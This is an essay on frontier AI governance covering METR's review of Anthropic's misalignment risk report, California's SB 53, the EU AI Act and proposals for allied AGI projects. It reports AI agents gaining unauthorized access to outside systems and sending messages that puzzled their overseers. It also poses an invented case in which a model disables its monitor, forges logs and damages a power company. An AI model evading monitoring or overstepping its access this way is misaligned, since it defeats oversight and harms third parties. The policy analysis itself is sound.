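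METR's October 2026 review dealt with a harder question, which was whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had addressed this in a 186-page report in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, explains that it also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on several claims:

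- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have kept hidden.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general. It might have missed one that appears only in certain situations, but the expected harm from that is low.
- If a model did try to do something catastrophic, monitoring and restrictions on its access would probably stop it in most cases.

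A catastrophe would therefore require that a model be willing and able to cause one and that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic gives reasons to doubt each of these conditions, but it admits that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes passages missing from the public one, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to the company's feedback, and none altered the review's conclusions.

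METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July 2026 was low. But METR thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR agreed because it judged Anthropic's models unable to cause a catastrophe, in which case it hardly matters whether they would try. But that reason will stop applying as the models become more capable, and METR did not find the rest of Anthropic's case strong enough to replace it.

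The material that Anthropic withheld from the public also affected the result. The internal version contained examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave these examples out of the public version, since they might show people how to evade its monitors. But outside readers learned that the missing examples made the monitoring look weaker only because METR had seen them and was able to say so.

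METR got better terms for its next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any important findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, and added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

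Anthropic set that threshold itself, and the August report describes how the company had recently updated it. Even an auditor with perfect access can only say whether a company has met a standard, and the company may be free to change that standard before the next audit.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not its competitors did. METR's October review began under an earlier arrangement and was done without this kind of access.

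Outside evaluators working inside a company could notice problems that nobody had thought to put in a report. One whose only job was to look for such problems might have understood the messages between agents that puzzled OpenAI's staff in May, or at least asked about them.

Preparing for an outside review can help a company find incidents it missed. After searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic announced in July that Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR then found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

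Amodei compared the proposal to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss supervisors it finds inconvenient, and they report to an agency that can penalize the bank. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

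Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people being audited would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

These ties haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic in public, and the field is so small that most qualified evaluators will know someone at a leading developer. Stricter rules about who may evaluate which company would help. The evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem, because hiring different evaluators can't solve it. Anthropic would have to give up its right to end their access, or a law would have to take that right away.

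### Voluntary standards and informal power

Kupor defends the voluntary approach mainly by arguing that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to regulate on the basis of "a static set of knowledge" and cause unintended harm. The Accord did move quickly, with its first deadlines only three months after the signing. The companies also know far more than legislators about how their models fail, and they can revise a control that doesn't work without waiting for Congress.

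A voluntary start could also improve later laws. The News International notes that internal controls and outside audits already appear in both state and federal draft rules. Companies that set up these controls and audits now will find it easier to comply later, and legislators will be able to see which kinds of audit find real problems.

But Kupor's argument applies more to detailed technical rules than to legislation in general. Congress could require an audit by someone the company can't dismiss and leave the methods to an agency that updates them every year. Under the Accord, the companies set their own "minimum internal standards". A developer that adopts a demanding standard may fall months behind a competitor that doesn't, and customers will have trouble telling the two apart.

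The voluntary approach also gives the executive branch power that is hard to see. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House used the center to pressure a company, the company might have no formal decision to challenge in court. It could refuse a voluntary review, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how expensive refusing a government request can be.

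Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord. Anthropic has to deal with him on its safety commitments while it is still fighting the exclusion in court, though he may never use his position against a company.

The December meeting also covered recent AI discoveries about cryptography. The White House said that the task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but companies that depend on the administration's goodwill have a reason not to contradict it. The public would have more reason to believe the companies if an auditor with the right to publish had reached the same conclusion.

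## California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act

California and the European Union limit developers by law, whereas the White House Accord depends on developers' agreement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Act is older and much broader, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2, 2026. Both laws mainly require developers to assess and report risks, and neither requires them to get permission before training a model.

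### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Goodwin, a law firm, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are companies or people who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning crosses the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenues, including those of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

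The revenue test doesn't count money from investors, so a startup with no sales could raise $10 billion and train one of the world's most capable models without becoming a large developer. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. It also wouldn't face the act's civil penalties for breaking the rules that do cover it, because those penalties apply only to large developers. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, including the revenue test.

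### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

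This definition mostly doesn't cover the danger that a company's leaders will use AI to seize power. A model that obeys the developer's chief executive isn't evading the developer's control, and an attack the chief executive directs has human oversight. A model with a secret loyalty might count, because it would be evading the control of the company as a whole, but the wording is ambiguous.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from its own staff as well as outsiders. Developers choose the standards, but the state can penalize a developer that breaks its own framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable.

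California's law gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since a vague framework is hard to violate. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication at least lets critics see the change and object.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

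- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

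The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incidents are defined so narrowly that if a foreign spy agency stole the weights of the best model in the world, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft unless it led to someone's death or injury.

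Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This is one of the law's most useful provisions, because much of the danger arises before a model is released. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law doesn't give officials a right to test the model themselves.

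### Whistleblowers and penalties

Officials therefore depend on employees to tell them what a developer has left out. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

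If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can quickly order the company to stop the retaliation, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director accused in it.

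The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a hidden loyalty in one might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. The new protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer with revenues of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the penalty. Penalties for many violations could add up, but a developer that hides one very serious incident has committed perhaps one or two.

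### The European duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring tools, and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this risk to include foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. This definition is much wider than California's and could plausibly cover a model that helps someone subvert an election.

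The compute threshold is also lower. A summary of the *EU AI Act* puts it at more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue test for these duties. They apply to any provider that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The provider must:

- notify the Commission that it has such a model;
- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale and use;
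- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* quotes the text;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack.

These provisions are short and general, so a code of practice fills in the details. According to the European Commission, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies by following the code, or it can meet the same duties in another way.

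The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that the AI Office gained on August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and make a provider take a model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

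A fine is probably a weaker threat to a developer than a ban from the European market. The developer could treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a ban would hurt its sales for as long as it lasted and might worry customers elsewhere. Rather than comply, the developer could leave Europe and sell elsewhere, which becomes more attractive if the Commission's demands would also delay the model's release in the United States.

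### The AI Office's first months

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to be ready.

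The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The channel for companies may prove important, because these companies test a model daily and lose money when its documentation is wrong.

It may have trouble following up on what it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. If ten developers each had three models to examine, the unit would have about one person per model. It can appoint outside experts, but many of the people best at evaluating these models work for the companies that make them.

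### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. It did not change the duties for models with systemic risk, the AI Office's powers over those models, or the maximum fines.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the standing of the code of practice. The Commission can no longer approve the code through a formal legal act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The omnibus explains that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies. A provider can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

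The amendment also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The office's officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

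These inspection powers stop at the EU's borders. Officials could seal a branch office in Dublin, but most leading developers keep their researchers and records in California. The AI Office would have to rely on written demands and the threat of penalties to obtain those records.

### An invented incident under both laws

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations but hasn't released it. The company uses the model in San Francisco to maintain its internal software. On March 1, 2027, engineers discover that the model had switched off a program that was monitoring it and forged the logs to hide this. It then broke into a Dutch power company's network and ruined equipment worth $20 million, but nobody was hurt.

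Under California's law, the damage is far too small to count as a catastrophe, so the model's deception is the only possible ground for requiring the developer to report the incident. The deception meets one condition for reporting because the engineers weren't running a test meant to provoke it. But the developer would also have to conclude that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That seems clear to me, and to most outsiders, when a model hides from its monitors and attacks a power company, but the developer makes the first judgment and has an obvious reason to decide otherwise.

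If the incident qualifies, the developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services by March 16. The office can review the report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't let the office order the developer to shut the model down or postpone its release. The attorney general could sue if the developer reported late, lied or broke its own framework. To get a court order changing how the developer tests its models, he would probably need to use other laws, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI.

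The public might never learn which company was involved. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office publishes only anonymized totals once a year. An incident from March 2027 would probably appear in the early 2028 report.

Under the AI Act, the damage in the Netherlands could easily count as a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, this means the act regulates only models on the EU market. If so, the developer would have nothing to report.

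The Commission could reply that maintaining a company's software isn't research, and that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It can also evaluate models before release, according to Stan's article on the new powers. But the developer probably has the better argument, because the reporting duty applies to those who provide a model to the European market, and the developer hasn't provided this one to anybody. Dutch prosecutors could still investigate the break-in under ordinary criminal law.

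| | California, before release | EU, before release | EU, if the model were on sale there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | Office of Emergency Services, if the deception shows a higher catastrophic risk | Probably nobody under the AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | "Without undue delay" |
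| What officials may order | Nothing directly, but the attorney general can sue for penalties | Probably nothing until the developer wants to sell the model | Access to the model, corrective measures or withdrawal from the market |
| What the public learns | Anonymized yearly totals | Whatever the developer or the victim discloses | No automatic publication of the incident report |

Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. As 高 reports, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. That would help only if the office has authority over models at that stage, which the exclusion makes doubtful.

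### Governments as users

Both laws restrict governments much less than developers. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence agency. If the police started using the same system to investigate ordinary crime, that use would fall under the act because the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security.

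The AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses has a legal basis, since EU countries kept responsibility for their own national security when they gave other powers to the Union. As a result, a developer must assess whether its general-purpose model could harm society as a whole, but a defense ministry that builds a military system on that model has no such duty under the act.

SB 53 places no comparable duties on government users. Agencies don't have to publish a framework for using powerful models or report losing control of one. The law's whistleblower section protects a developer's employees, but not soldiers or civil servants who see an official misusing AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

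SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could let the federal government weaken the developer's duties. For example, if a Pentagon contract required a developer to keep every failure of a classified model secret, the developer could argue that it must not report those failures to California. If that argument succeeded, the contract would override part of a state law without a vote in Congress.

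The US Constitution prevents California from regulating federal operations. The state could have put duties on its own agencies and police, but it didn't do so in SB 53. Limits on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI would have to come mainly from Congress or, in Europe, from national parliaments.

### The fight over state laws

The federal government has also tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws altogether. Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a White House attempt to stop state laws by executive order and a court dispute over Colorado's AI law.

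The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It has contested every federal move in that direction since December 2025. Its argument is strong for the president, who can't repeal a state statute by signing an order. It is less clear for agencies, whose rules can override state law if Congress has given them the authority. The dispute there is whether an older statute, written without these models in mind, gives an agency that authority over AI.

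In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would likely block SB 53, but state laws on how people use AI might survive. In exchange, the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

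The main argument for federal preemption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If states set conflicting rules, the developer has to follow the strictest or build several versions, and California's legislators end up making policy for people who can't vote them out. California accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, which overrides any rules on catastrophic risk that its cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

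Opponents of preemption reply that a freeze could remove working protections before Congress has replaced them. AI can also change a lot in three years. Three years before the draft appeared, the best public model was GPT-4, which could not reliably carry out a long software task by itself. State and federal rules also don't have to conflict. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least about as strict.

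The draft's compulsory audits would be an improvement on SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit. However, the draft would also remove California's incident reports and whistleblower protection. Whether the audits would make up for that loss depends on who chooses the auditors and what happens after a bad finding. A safety group quoted by Roll Call thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

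After the November 2026 elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Trump can still veto a bill, so a federal law would probably need to offer Democrats stronger duties than the June draft did, and give the White House and the developers some relief from state rules.

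## Proposals for an AI project shared among allied governments

California's law and the EU's AI Act put few limits on what governments do with AI. Some researchers have suggested that allied governments build the most advanced AI together, so that each has some means of restraining the others. This would move most or all of the leading work into one project. Whether that is wise depends on how it would affect the race to develop AI, security and the concentration of power.

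### One project or several

A single Western project to build AGI would have no Western competitor, so it could spend more time on safety. The gain may be smaller than it looks. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that teams inside the project might still race one another, and that regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

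The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow US development. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find pausing politically difficult.

Fewer projects mean fewer chances for a disastrous mistake. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer only if its own chance of losing control were lower than that. One with a 30% chance, perhaps because it was racing China, would be slightly worse.

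A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and a strong motive to steal them. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard.

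A single project would more clearly concentrate power, because it would have no Western competitor to expose misconduct and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to everyone else. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any of several companies could. Its designers could limit its legal authority and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But leaders could reverse these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling to survive.

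Hadshar and Davidson concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that centralizing AI development would probably do more harm than good. They thought the quality of the arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. For example, a single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Or separate developers could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

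They also reject the idea that centralization is inevitable. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but not necessarily a single one. If training costs each developer $100 billion and the market brings in $250 billion, two equal developers can each earn $125 billion and cover their costs. If one developer pulled far ahead, the government could require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model.

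Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors a project run by several democracies, mainly because the other governments could stop any one country from using AGI to become a dictatorship. The case for a shared project therefore depends heavily on whether the members could do that in practice.

### Four institutions built on access to chips

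*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could grow in stages over years or decades. The main reward for taking part in any of them would be access to the newest AI chips.

| Institution | Early stages | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Developers assess risks before large training runs and improve their security | Auditors check data centers, and regulators decide whether developers may release risky models |
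| International AI Agency | National institutes test models and share results, and governments agree on standards at AI summits | The agency monitors compliance and tries out inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Members keep a registry of the newest chips and audit it at random | Chips carry security features, and members stop large exports to countries that break the agency's standards |
| US-led allied partnership | Members agree on a pilot project and train one model | Members pay for larger models, absorb other projects and make agreements with adversaries |

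Belfield's agency would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. That help gives countries a reason to accept inspections, and Belfield's agency would similarly promote access to AI. Its inspectors could check a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment, and wouldn't need to see what the data center was computing.

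Inspections could take a long time to arrange. The IAEA's members didn't agree on their model for inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after founding it. Belfield expects the AI agency to consist of US allies and exclude China, because of worries about espionage and China's objections to US export controls on chips. In that case, the agency couldn't inspect China, the country its members worry about most.

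The chips agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. The agreement could work because only a few companies, all in the United States or allied countries, can carry out certain steps in making advanced chips. Countries also can't easily stockpile chips, since new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

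Members could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the response. If smugglers had moved the chip from Europe to China, the response would take longer to arrive. The agreement would still encourage smuggling and push excluded countries to make their own chips. It would also anger countries that buy many chips but have weak AI rules, just as the nuclear treaty angers countries that think it protects a privileged few.

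The case for all four institutions assumes that the best AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better methods made that much computing power unnecessary.

### Bringing private developers into the partnership

People often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet program, because AI has far more military uses than particle physics. Lockheed Martin leads the F-35 program, and allied countries share the costs and get access according to how much they contribute. The program is also known for delays and cost overruns, which a shared AI project could face too.

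In the pilot, governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips and use them to train one leading model, with thorough testing before, during and after training. If this went well, they would decide whether to pay for a larger model every year or two. Members could build trust this way before committing hundreds of billions of dollars.

The partnership wouldn't ban private developers from training the largest models, but chip companies would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. After moving to the next generation, the partnership could sell its older chips to licensed companies and public agencies in member countries. A private developer could join the partnership, train smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models for its own customers.

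This would be very close to a ban for a company that wants to build the best model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under direct US government control, makes the same point about a government monopoly on the necessary computers.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resisting misuse. It ranks second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and several depend on the allies having real influence. Yet he expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies and companies only notified or consulted.

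He recognizes that reducing about four leading projects to one would concentrate power. His safeguards include oversight by Congress and the courts, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring by the international agency. Allies would also demand information before paying, which would make it harder to hide a training run from them. They could also leave if they objected strongly enough.

The allies' threat to leave is most useful while the project still needs their money and chips. If they left after the project had built AGI, they would lose what they had contributed, and the United States would probably still have the model.

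### Nationalization and part ownership

Belfield thinks the United States is very unlikely to nationalize its AI companies. It would have to pay their market price, or take them for less and face fierce legal and political opposition. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.4 trillion at its November 2026 offering price. A public-private partnership would let companies keep making money from their models, so they would have more reason to cooperate.

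Part ownership of AI companies would be cheaper than a shared project. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And* (June 2026) described a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic was not taking part. However, a US stake would not give other countries any profits or control.

Sharing the cost is one of Belfield's main arguments for including allies, but it now looks weaker. He thought even the largest companies would have to risk the whole company to build a data center costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has since committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Government money could still matter if the next step costs several trillion.

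### Why countries joined Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model because communications satellites, like AI, were mainly commercial but also mattered a great deal to governments.

In 1960, the American telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellite system. It would probably have served mostly rich countries, where the telephone traffic was. The US government wanted a global system that would bring the US influence in developing countries and a quick success in the space race. In 1962, Congress created a private company called COMSAT to build the global system with other countries. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

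The United States had the technology and money to act alone. But imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled the propaganda victory, and the United States needed their permission to put ground stations on their territory. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. They got a say in decisions, free use of the inventions and a share of the contracts when their companies' bids were competitive.

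Negotiators finished the first agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, partly by leaving out the Soviet Union and developing countries and partly by making the agreement temporary. The Europeans accepted terms that favored the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be in a stronger position.

### A vote in 1964

Each member of Intelsat had a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected telephone traffic and counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which increased the US share.

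The treaty, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 votes out of 100. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Other European members shared the remaining 9.9. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in total. After 60 days without agreement, the required margin for some budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 votes, or 69.5 in total.

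Suppose the United States wanted to give a satellite contract to an American manufacturer:

| Members in favor | Votes | First vote (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails | Fails |

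If all the European members objected, they could block the contract for 60 days. After that, the United States could approve the contract with the support of its three allies outside Europe, which together had exactly the 8.5 votes it needed. On questions without the 60-day rule, such as satellite fees, the Europeans could keep blocking the United States for as long as they stayed united. The United States could always block the other members. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, but they knew during negotiations which members could block a decision.

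New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but their combined share could never exceed 17%. The US share therefore could not fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%.

### How US control declined

The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973. Members' votes depended on their actual use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important board decisions needed approval from either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held.

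With 40% of the vote, the United States needed support from other members to pass anything, and it could no longer block every decision alone. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could outvote it, so it needed three other governors on its side to prevent this. COMSAT also lost its role as manager, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and fiber-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

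The United States had accepted this loss of influence in advance because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. It also expected its technological lead to shrink. A country that leads in AI might expect its lead to grow, particularly if AI speeds up its research, and would then have much less reason to promise its allies more power later.

### An Intelsat for AGI

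Forethought proposes a project with nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The others are Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to making chips. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, but Taiwan could join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the AI.

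Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out a plan in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, including non-members, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make most decisions alone, but decisions about releasing models or their weights, or about the principles for training them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Giving allies influence over only a few decisions is meant to make the project quicker to run and easier for the United States to accept.

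Forethought's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, but its draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity and gives companies none. If companies bought the entire 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds threshold alone. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree would still protect the allies, but the draft treaty omits it. Giving each country a fixed share of the votes, independent of its equity, would solve this problem.

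### What each side could bargain with

| Party | What it could offer | What it could threaten | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developers, data centers and military protection | To build AGI alone | It would have to share secrets and some decisions |
| Chip-making allies | Chips and the machines that make them | To stop supplying them, or to supply China | They rely on the United States for defense |
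| Other allies | Researchers, electricity and customers | To close their markets or start a rival project | They might pay for AI that they can't control |
| Developers | Models, expertise and staff | To sue or cooperate slowly | They could lose profits and independence |

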